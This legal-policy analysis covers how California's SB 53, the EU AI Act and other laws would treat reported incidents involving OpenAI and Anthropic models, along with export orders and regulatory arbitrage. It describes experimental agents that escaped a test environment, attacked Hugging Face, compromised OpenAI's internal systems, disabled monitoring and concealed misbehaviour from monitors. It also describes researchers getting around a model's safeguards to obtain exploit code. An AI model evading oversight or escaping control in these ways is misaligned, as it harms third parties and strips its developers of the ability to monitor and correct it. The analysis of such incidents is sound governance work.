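The exception for evaluations probably would not have helped OpenAI. It covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to make the models hack.

The state also had a reasonable argument about catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents had attacked an outside company for days without human direction, which is fairly good evidence that similar models could do much worse. OpenAI could reply that breaking into an AI hosting platform is weak evidence that a model could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

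Deception is the hardest condition to prove. A model can escape without deceiving its developer, and public accounts of the Hugging Face case mostly describe an escape and an attack on a third party. Misleading Hugging Face would not count, because the model has to deceive the developer. Cheating on the evaluation comes closer, since a false score would mislead OpenAI. The state would still have to show that the score was part of OpenAI's controls, for example because the company used it to decide how tightly to restrict the model.

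The clause could therefore have applied if OpenAI's records showed that the models hid their activity from its monitors. California has not publicly taken that position about Hugging Face. But Boone reports that the state's complaint alleges more generally that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior".

A later disclosure fits the clause better because it involves agents that OpenAI was using internally and that interfered with its own oversight. According to Boone's account of the complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that these agents were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception, and that they did so in a way that demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The public can't find out whether OpenAI reported this to California, because incident reports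 are confidential.

### Serious incidents under EU law

The EU AI Act also defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it causes, but it sets a much lower minimum. An incident qualifies if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
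- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident can involve a single victim, and property damage below $1 billion can qualify. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for its signatories, including OpenAI.

| Type of incident | First report due |
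|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to people's health or fundamental rights, or to property or the environment | 15 days |

After the first report, the company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. California requires only a short account of what happened and why it qualifies, and lets the developer decide whether to amend that account later.

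The Hugging Face break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which would give OpenAI five days. But OpenAI could raise two objections.

The Act's own definition doesn't list cybersecurity breaches. A company that had not signed the Code could argue that it had to report only breaches that seriously harmed property or violated fundamental rights, for instance by exposing personal data. This argument would be awkward for OpenAI to make, since it agreed to follow the Code.

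OpenAI could also object that the Act did not yet cover the experimental models the agents ran on, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". The Commission could answer that Article 55 also requires providers to deal with systemic risks from development, and that an experimental version of a model already on sale remains part of that model. No court has settled this. SB 53 contains no such exclusion, so California's law may cover more unreleased models than the EU's.

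### What OpenAI reported in Europe

The Commission confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, according to Cornelißen. The Commission does not appear to have confirmed a report about Hugging Face.

The deadline for the wiki case is unclear. If the agents accessed parts of the site without permission, OpenAI might have had five days to report it. If they seriously damaged the operator's property, it would have had 15. If they did neither, the event may not have been a serious incident, and OpenAI may have filed the report as a precaution.

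Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because, as Cornelißen notes, the technology site The Next Web reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the case for weeks before they confirmed it. If they learned of it on August 15, to take a hypothetical date, the five-day deadline would have been August 20 and the 15-day deadline August 30. A report filed after the public confirmation on September 5 would then have missed both. If OpenAI filed in August, it may have met its deadline before the public knew about the case.

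Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take.

The Commission would also have difficulty penalizing a failure to report the Hugging Face break-in, because its power to fine companies began only on August 2, 2026, after the break-in. It could argue, however, that a company that still had not reported by then was continuing to break the law.

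In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Uuk lists the subjects:

- how many incidents there had been
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response
- reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor

The first question suggests that incident reports had not given the Commission a full count. That could happen even if both companies obeyed the law, since they don't have to report an escape that causes no serious harm. The Commission can learn about near misses that fall outside the definition of a serious incident by asking directly. California's attorney general has to use a subpoena to get similar information.

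### The same facts in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's four definitions, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have fallen below their reporting thresholds too. If so, their 72-hour deadline would not have applied.

If the deception clause did apply, the deadlines would have differed considerably. OpenAI knew about the break-in by July 21 at the latest, because it announced it that day. Counting from then, reports would have been due on these dates:

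| Jurisdiction | Latest date for the first report |
|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, had their laws been in force | July 24 |
| EU Code, as a serious cybersecurity breach | July 26 |
| California | August 5 |

OpenAI must have known about the incidents before it announced them, so the real deadlines would have been somewhat earlier. Even so, California's 15-day window is long enough that the public announcement may have come before the deadline.

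These deadlines all depend on what the company knows, so a developer with poor monitoring can lawfully report later than one with good monitoring. The advantage would be smaller in Illinois, where the deadline runs from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If OpenAI did overlook weeks of warning signs, as the complaint alleges, Illinois could have argued that those signs were enough to support such a belief.

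The discarded first version of New York's RAISE Act would have fit these incidents better, because it also required reports of some events that injured nobody, including a critical failure of a model's controls. The escape from OpenAI's test environment would very likely have qualified, and OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it.

California might still have learned about the break-in from the regular summaries that OpenAI must send the state on catastrophic risk from internal use. If OpenAI reassessed that risk after the break-in, it should have included the result in a summary, possibly months later.

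### The changes OpenAI asked for

OpenAI published its request for a stronger SB 53 on August 21, a month after announcing the break-in. Constantin reports that it was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, and it had lobbied against the bill the year before.

The request had two main parts. Developers would have to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation as well as after release. They would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models could not get around internal security controls. According to Constantin, OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of these incidents, covering model behavior that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information.

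The monitoring duty addresses a weakness in SB 53, which penalizes a company for failing to report an incident it has discovered but doesn't directly require it to look for incidents. A company that promises in its own framework to monitor its models could be bound to do so, but another company could promise less.

The proposed definition would have covered the Hugging Face break-in without proof of injury or deception. It also includes conduct that "could" compromise a third party's information, so a failed attack might count. But it would leave out some events in California's complaint.

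| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's definition | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Only if the models deceived OpenAI | Covered | Probably covered, with a 5-day deadline |
| Messages on the Austrian wiki | Very unlikely | Probably not covered | OpenAI filed a report |
| Agents compromising OpenAI's own systems | Only if they deceived OpenAI | Not covered | Possibly covered, with a 5-day deadline |

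The last row refers to the complaint's allegation that groups of experimental agents compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure. This may be more worrying than an attack on another company, because a model that controls its developer's systems could interfere with the safeguards meant to contain it. OpenAI's definition excludes such an event because the victim is not a third party. The stronger internal security that OpenAI requests would help prevent such an event, but would not by itself require the company to disclose one.

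OpenAI also had commercial reasons to ask for stricter rules. It said publicly that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted in the same article, said that competitors might find such costs harder to absorb. A monitoring duty would spare start-ups if lawmakers added it to SB 53's framework rules, but it would apply to every frontier developer if they added it to the law's incident-reporting rules.

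No bill containing OpenAI's changes appears to exist yet. OpenAI requested them ten days before the end of California's two-year legislative session, and the new Legislature first meets on December 7, 2026. On September 4, lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois asked the companies to agree on a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The lawmakers included SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, who also thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the stricter bill he vetoed in 2024, Pho reports.

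Newsom's September order to state agencies raised the possibility of defining critical safety incidents more broadly. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links the order to alarm over the OpenAI agent incidents. The recommendations Newsom published in November go much further than OpenAI's request.

### The subpoena and the lawsuit

State attorneys general acted without waiting for new legislation. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that Pennsylvania, which has no frontier AI statute, was joining a coalition of 15 states seeking answers about the break-in.

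California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) linked the subpoena to a series of incidents. The complaint accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by responding to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and by refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knew about.

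OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of those cases may have fallen outside SB 53's definitions, so the office might never have learned of them from incident reports.

Bonta sued on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and the complaint's caption invokes two laws:

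- **Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code.** This is California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.
- **Section 3494 of the Civil Code.** This lets public officials act to end a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people.

The complaint's allegations match these laws fairly closely. To support the claim of a deceptive business practice, it alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, when it knew that its testing environment was flawed. The nuisance claim is based on the danger to anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe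 experiments".

SB 53 isn't in the caption, but California could still use it to support an unfair competition claim. Under Section 17200, the state can treat a breach of another law as an "unlawful" practice, and SB 53 forbids OpenAI from violating its own safety framework. The state would have to show that OpenAI had done so.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the break-in and strengthened its safeguards.

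### Whether general law binds OpenAI more tightly

| | SB 53 | Unfair competition and nuisance law |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any |
| What the state must prove | A breach of a specific duty | An unfair, unlawful or fraudulent practice, or a public nuisance |
| Minimum injury or damage | Required for most kinds of incident | No fixed amount |
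| Deadline for telling the state | 15 days | None |
| Main remedies | Up to $1 million per violation | Court orders, surrender of profits and civil penalties |

The general laws have fewer gaps, because under them Bonta doesn't need to show that an experimental model exceeded the compute threshold or that anyone suffered a bodily injury.

Their fines are not necessarily larger. The unfair competition law normally allows up to $2,500 per violation, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted one violation for each customer OpenAI misled.

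A court order could matter more than either fine. If Bonta wins one under general law, it could require OpenAI to contain and monitor its experimental models in a particular way. That would restrict the company's testing more tightly than SB 53 does, because SB 53 lets OpenAI decide what its safety framework promises about testing.

The case will be hard to win. OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed a few organizations rather than the public at large, that a possible future attack is too uncertain to count as a nuisance, and that its statements about safeguards were true when it made them. The case may take years, and a judge with no expertise in AI would have to decide what adequate containment means. Until then, other developers won't know exactly what the law requires of them, although those that disclosed similar escapes have good reason to tighten their testing.

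General law is also a poor substitute for a reporting duty. It sets no deadline for OpenAI to tell the state about the next escape, and it may discourage the company from disclosing one voluntarily. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in itself, and Bonta's complaint cites the company's later reports about agents that disabled monitoring and models that are harder to supervise. A developer that discovers a similar problem now has to consider that an honest account could become evidence against it. A broader definition of a critical safety incident would require the developer to report the problem regardless.

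## The June 2026 US export order and other conflicts between duties

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, unless it obtained a license. EU law can require a developer to give European officials access to a model. A company facing both demands might be unable to obey one without breaking the other.

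That would be a true conflict rather than duplication. A company can escape many such conflicts by withdrawing the model, because duties that depend on selling it usually end when sales stop.

### What the Commerce Department ordered

Anthropic had released both models on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program.

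Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of this, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, threatening criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

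The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's employees in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign nationals" excludes lawful US residents but includes organizations incorporated abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers, including Americans.

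Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. The company wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official told Fox Business that the company had been unwilling to address the government's concerns.

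### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that a particular export now needs a license. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly about shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

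Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows Commerce to require a license where an item might reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. This second ground is an odd fit because the ban also covered Canadians and Britons.

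Both grounds require Anthropic to have exported something. A user abroad sends a prompt and receives an answer, but not the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress is also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department doesn't already have it.

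Commerce could reply that a foreign lab can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, by training its own model on the first model's answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from it.

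Members of Congress questioned the order on June 18 in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), calling it "a significant new application of export control authorities". Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later. No court appears to have ruled on whether the order was lawful.

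### How the order ended

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | General release | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12–26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26–30 | No customers | Approved US organizations |
| From July 1 | General release | Approved US organizations, with others added later |

On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he said Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for both models. He lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

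By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also stops harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code as Fable 5. If so, the order did little to keep that capability from attackers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order took the models away from defenders, including some at international partners.

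According to DW, Anthropic also agreed in the settlement to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the US government. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if it failed to do so. Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to its most capable models before release. President Trump's June 2 executive order had made such cooperation voluntary, but Anthropic now has a strong reason to treat it as compulsory.

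### Whether the order clashed with EU law

The order does not seem to have forced Anthropic to break EU law, mainly because the AI Office had no power to demand access to a model until August 2, a month after the order ended.

The Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, already called for outside evaluators in June. But these evaluators normally test a model before release, and Anthropic had finished that stage. The UK's AI Security Institute was among the outside groups that tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The Code also requires access after release to the most capable version on the market, but Anthropic had taken both models off the market everywhere, so neither had such a version for those 18 days.

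Absence from the EU market explains less. It fits an earlier Mythos model, which Anthropic had not made available in the EU by mid-April. But Fable 5 was probably on sale there from June 9, since Anthropic had deployed it to hundreds of millions of people and restored it to users "globally" in July. Staying out of the EU also might not have ended every duty. Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier suggested in April that a signatory must assess risks from a service it "may or may not" offer in Europe.

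A similar order today could create a true conflict. Suppose the Commerce Department bans foreign access to a model in March 2027, after it has been on sale in the EU for two months, and the AI Office then demands the weights to check the developer's bioweapons tests. The developer would risk criminal penalties in the United States if it handed them over without a license, and an EU fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover if it refused. Withdrawing the model might not help, because the AI Office could still investigate the two months it was on sale.

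The developer would have two ways to try to satisfy both governments:

- **Ask for a license.** Commerce could approve a transfer to the AI Office alone, as it approved trusted partners in June. The developer would depend on Commerce deciding before the EU deadline.
- **Propose a US evaluator.** The AI Office can appoint independent experts. A US company whose testers were all citizens or lawful residents could examine the model in the United States and send its findings to Brussels. The AI Office would have to agree, and Commerce might still object if the findings contained sensitive technical details.

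If both governments refused to compromise, the developer would have to break one law. It could ask the Commission for a lower fine because it was obeying a US order, but it could not count on getting one.

Orders that only restrict a model are easier to obey together. If the US Commerce Department banned foreign access to a model and the European Commission recalled it from the EU market, the developer would obey both by withdrawing it. Orders conflict only when one government requires access that another forbids.

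### How ENISA came to test the models

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 through negotiation. It advises on and supports cyber defense but doesn't enforce the AI Act, so its tests are separate from the AI Office's power to evaluate models.

The talks began before the export order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the two sides still had to agree on how to keep the model secure in European hands. They were also discussing how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

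Eleven days after Bloomberg's report, the export order made it illegal for Anthropic to give ENISA the new model without a license. After the order ended, Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US organizations for a time, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government on access for international partners. On September 10, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). ENISA had already received an earlier OpenAI cyber model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026).

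The order was in force for 18 days of a wait that lasted more than three months, so it can explain only part of the delay. The security terms were already unsettled when the order began, and Anthropic's need to coordinate with US officials may have mattered more afterward.

Anthropic released the newest version, Mythos 5.1, to approved partners on September 1, but the technology site Techzine reports that ENISA didn't get it. The EU is building a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, which could settle some of the security questions before the next negotiation.

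The UK institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 for testing before release either, although similar US organizations did, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. No export order was in force, and the institute has no legal right to test a model, so Anthropic could refuse without breaking the law in either country. The AI Office, however, could turn a refusal into a legal dispute.

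### Publishing in California and filing confidentially in the EU

California's public risk summaries don't conflict with the EU's confidential model reports, because the EU's duty of confidentiality binds the Commission, not the developer. A developer may publish anything it has sent to the Commission.

One procedure can therefore satisfy both. Suppose a company launches a model in California and the EU on May 3, 2027. It writes the full EU model report first, then cuts it down to a public version without trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. On launch day it sends the full report to the AI Office and publishes the short one.

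The company's confidential report to the AI Office has to agree with what it tells the public. If the company told the AI Office that a bioweapons test was inconclusive but told the public that the model had passed, it could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements. California might have trouble proving the violation, since the Commission may be unable to share the report.

### Different rules on redaction

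SB 53 lets a company redact more than the Code of Practice does, because the Code's only exception for the model report concerns national security laws. The company can keep one complete original and mark each sensitive passage as hidden from the public only or from the AI Office too. Very few passages should need to be hidden from the AI Office.

The sample answers that the Code requires could fall under US export controls, because a sample from a weapons test might contain controlled information. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised the possibility that individual AI outputs could count as controlled technology, according to Harvard Law Review. If so, emailing such a sample to Brussels might require an export license. The Code's exception for national security laws would probably let the company black out the controlled part and send the rest.

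A foreign secrecy rule could be harder to reconcile with SB 53, whose redaction clause doesn't mention foreign law. If a French court ordered a developer not to name a hospital where its model failed, the developer could still describe the failure in its transparency report, because California asks for summaries of risk assessments rather than the underlying records.

### Reporting an incident while a flaw is still secret

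Security teams often keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it, because anyone who learns of it could exploit it. The 72-hour deadline for incident reports in New York and Illinois may pass before a fix is ready.

But reporting an incident doesn't require a company to reveal how to repeat it. Suppose a model deceives its developer by exploiting an unknown flaw in the monitoring software, and the event also counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code. The developer could tell the state offices within 72 hours that the model had evaded monitoring, without describing the flaw. It could make a similar first report to the AI Office within five days. Once it had fixed the software, it could explain the cause in an update.

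Anthropic's commitments to the US government also fit this procedure. The company has agreed to notify US officials about significant jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and to give them its threat intelligence reports before publishing them. It can alert US officials first and the AI Office a day later. A conflict would arise only if US officials could also forbid it to tell the AI Office, and the published commitments don't give them that power.

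### Keeping records and deleting them

A company can easily meet different minimum retention periods by keeping each record for the longest period that applies. Suppose a developer publishes a redacted transparency report when it releases a model in March 2028, then withdraws the model in September 2030. California requires it to keep the unredacted report for five years, until March 2033. Illinois requires it to keep the model's audit reports for as long as it deploys the model plus five years, until September 2035. If the developer keeps all these reports until September 2035, it meets both rules.

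A maximum retention period is more difficult because EU data protection law generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, while safety teams may want to keep users' conversations to study misuse. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to investigate jailbreaks, and said the change carried "real costs" with customers.

A developer can usually comply with both retention and deletion rules by keeping conversations separate from compliance records. It could delete ordinary conversations after 30 days, keep those it needs to investigate an incident, and remove names and other personal details before adding anything to its long-term compliance records. The laws would conflict only if one required the developer to keep an identifiable conversation after another required its deletion. That should be rare, because the retention rules in California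 and Illinois concern company documents and audit reports.

### Whether a patchwork makes compliance impossible or only costly

Companies appear able to comply with the main safety duties of different jurisdictions at the same time, although opponents of separate AI laws sometimes suggest that no company could comply with a patchwork. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a framework for California and have signed the EU's Code. Whether they follow every promise is disputed, but none of the disputes so far involves one safety law forbidding what another requires.

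A better-supported complaint is that companies don't always know which rules apply. Faveri and colleagues write that firms working across borders can be unsure whether local rules cover them, and whom to hire to check their compliance. This uncertainty costs money in legal advice even when the laws turn out to be compatible. Google's charitable arm funded the report, and Google would benefit from more consistent rules, though Faveri and colleagues declare no conflicts of interest.

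Companies also object to what the rules require, which is a separate issue from whether the rules differ between jurisdictions. In its response to the EU's Code, Google warned that slower approvals and requirements exposing trade secrets could discourage AI development in Europe. Anthropic has argued for "flexible, lightweight requirements" that apply only to the largest developers. A single worldwide law could still contain the requirements Google criticized.

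Anthropic warned in its October 2026 IPO filing that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). The company also said that government actions could cost it revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

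The filing also warns that stricter regulation in the West could help competitors elsewhere grow faster, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). The filing describes a future in which Washington restricts sales to China while Beijing restricts American models. Both restrictions would shrink Anthropic's market, but the company could obey both governments by staying out of China.

A company preparing to sell shares has a legal incentive to mention anything that might go wrong, so investors should not read these warnings as predictions. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). None of these accounts describes Anthropic telling investors that it can't obey both the state laws and the AI Act.

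There doesn't seem to be a reliable public estimate of what it costs a frontier developer to comply with all these laws. A useful estimate would separate the cost of safety work from the cost of repeating paperwork. The invented figures below illustrate why.

| | Developer with $600 million in revenue | Developer with $30 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, safeguards and one main framework | $40 million | $40 million |
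| Extra filings, registrations and legal advice | $6 million | $6 million |
| Total as a share of revenue | 7.7% | 0.15% |
| Extra cost of having several laws, as a share of revenue | 1% | 0.02% |

If one law replaced all the others but required the same tests, either developer would save at most $6 million a year. Attributing the whole $46 million to differences between laws would therefore exaggerate the benefit of a single law. The smaller company would still gain more from simpler filing, relative to its size.

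Even the full $46 million would be minor for Anthropic, which had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Delays could cost it far more than paperwork. In June it lost 18 days of sales of its newest models to an order it had no time to prepare for, whereas the state laws and the EU's Code set most of their deadlines in advance.

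## Whether developers avoid stricter jurisdictions

A company's decision counts as regulatory arbitrage only if the company made it to take advantage of looser rules, and a late launch in Europe or a new data center in Texas can have many other reasons.

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have left California or changed where it trains its models because of SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. Companies have withheld or delayed some AI products in the EU, but the best evidence suggests they usually did so because of privacy law rather than the AI Act.

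| Form of avoidance | What would show it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the company or its training | A move soon after a law passes, with records that name the law | Cheaper electricity, land or taxes |
| Withholding or delaying a product | A delay only where the strict law applies | Other laws, missing translations, a shortage of chips |
| Excluding users through a license | Terms that end the company's duties in the excluded territory | Fear of lawsuits under other laws |
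| Declining a voluntary code | Weaker testing than the code requires | A dispute about what the law itself requires |
| Keeping a model in-house | Heavy internal use of a finished model with no release planned | Unfinished safety work, secrecy, a shortage of chips |

### Moving the company or its training

If a developer moved its headquarters and staff from San Francisco to Austin, Texas, but kept its customers in New York, those customers would be enough to keep it under New York's law from January 1, 2027. That law has most of the same duties as California's SB 53. SB 53 has no territorial clause, so it might still apply after the move. If it didn't, the company would save little more than the cost of filing in one state.

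To avoid all three state laws, a developer would have to turn away customers in New York and Illinois, and perhaps in California too. About a fifth of Americans live in those three states. The EU AI Act would still apply to any model the developer sold in the EU.

Moving a training run out of California does even less to avoid SB 53, because the act counts the operations wherever the computers are. Developers were training models outside California before the act existed, so a new data center in another state is poor evidence of avoidance. A company memo that gave SB 53 as the reason for the location would be much better evidence.

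Location matters more for whistleblower protections. SB 53's special protections cover safety employees based in California, and New York's act has no such rules. A company could therefore take its safety team outside these protections by moving it from San Francisco to New York City, without losing customers. No company appears to have done this.

Developers of general-purpose AI models can't choose a lenient national regulator within the EU, because the AI Office supervises all such models. The risk that companies will seek out lenient regulators is greater for other kinds of AI. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns of "sandbox arbitrage" between member states. A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under a regulator's supervision, and companies might choose the country with the most convenient one. These sandboxes mainly serve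 high-risk systems such as hiring tools. There is little company behavior to study yet, because the EU has postponed the deadline for setting up sandboxes to August 2027, according to *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn from such tests.

### How often new models reach Europe late

The main systematic study is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares their availability in the EU and the UK with their availability in the US, and uses public sources to assess the most likely reason for each delay.

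| Share of releases that companies delayed or withheld | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Meta | About 26% | About 15% |

The study counts 68 delays and non-releases, apparently treating the EU and the UK as separate cases. It tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as limited computing power or missing language support. The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release.

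The UK figures support that conclusion. The UK has data protection law similar to the EU's but no equivalent of the AI Act, and companies held back models there too. GovAI attributes the higher rate of held-back models in the EU to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how data protection law applies to language models.

The data in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) end too early to show how companies respond to enforcement of the AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026. The paper cautions that enforcement could still create barriers.

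The reasons for the delays are also less certain than the dates. Public sources often repeat a company's own explanation, and a company that wants the EU to relax a law has an incentive to blame that law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) raised the possibility that several technology companies had strategic motives for postponing AI features in the EU.

GovAI found no publicly released model that the four companies delayed in the EU or withheld from it in the first five months of 2026. At the study's average pace, they would have released about 20 models in that time. Even if each had an 11% chance of delay, there would be about a one-in-ten chance of seeing none. The result fits a longer decline in delays but doesn't prove that they have ended.

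No comparable study appears to cover the months since enforcement began. Even a full year of data might not settle the question, because GovAI's data averaged about 47 releases a year, of which companies delayed or withheld about five in the EU. A rise to seven or eight could easily be chance. John Lidiard, a co-author of the GovAI study, wants policymakers to consider such delays when they design AI rules, according to *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026).

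### Delayed products and the laws that companies blamed

Consumer products seem to reach Europe later than models do. Euronews (2025) put the typical wait for major American technology products at three to five months, but noted that regulation doesn't cause every delay. A chatbot inside a messaging app raises questions about users' data and competition that the model alone may not.

In June 2024 Apple said it would delay three AI features in the EU because of uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that regulates the largest online platforms, DW reports. Apple Intelligence, the company's package of AI features, later reached EU users with the iOS 18.4 update, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.

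TechRepublic also reports that Meta's chatbot arrived in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram in the EU 18 months after its US launch. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, took nine months to reach eight member states. TechRepublic attributes these delays to regulation in general. Both products reached the EU before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, although the companies may already have been preparing for them.

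Some other cases are hard to attribute to the AI Act. OpenAI's video generator Sora was unavailable in both the EU and the UK after its launch in late 2024, according to Fortune (2025), so an EU law can't be the whole reason. GovAI found that Anthropic took 71 days to open the Claude 3 Opus web app to EU users in 2024, but software developers in the EU could build on the same model from the day of the US release. A company avoiding rules on the model itself would have withheld both the app and developer access.

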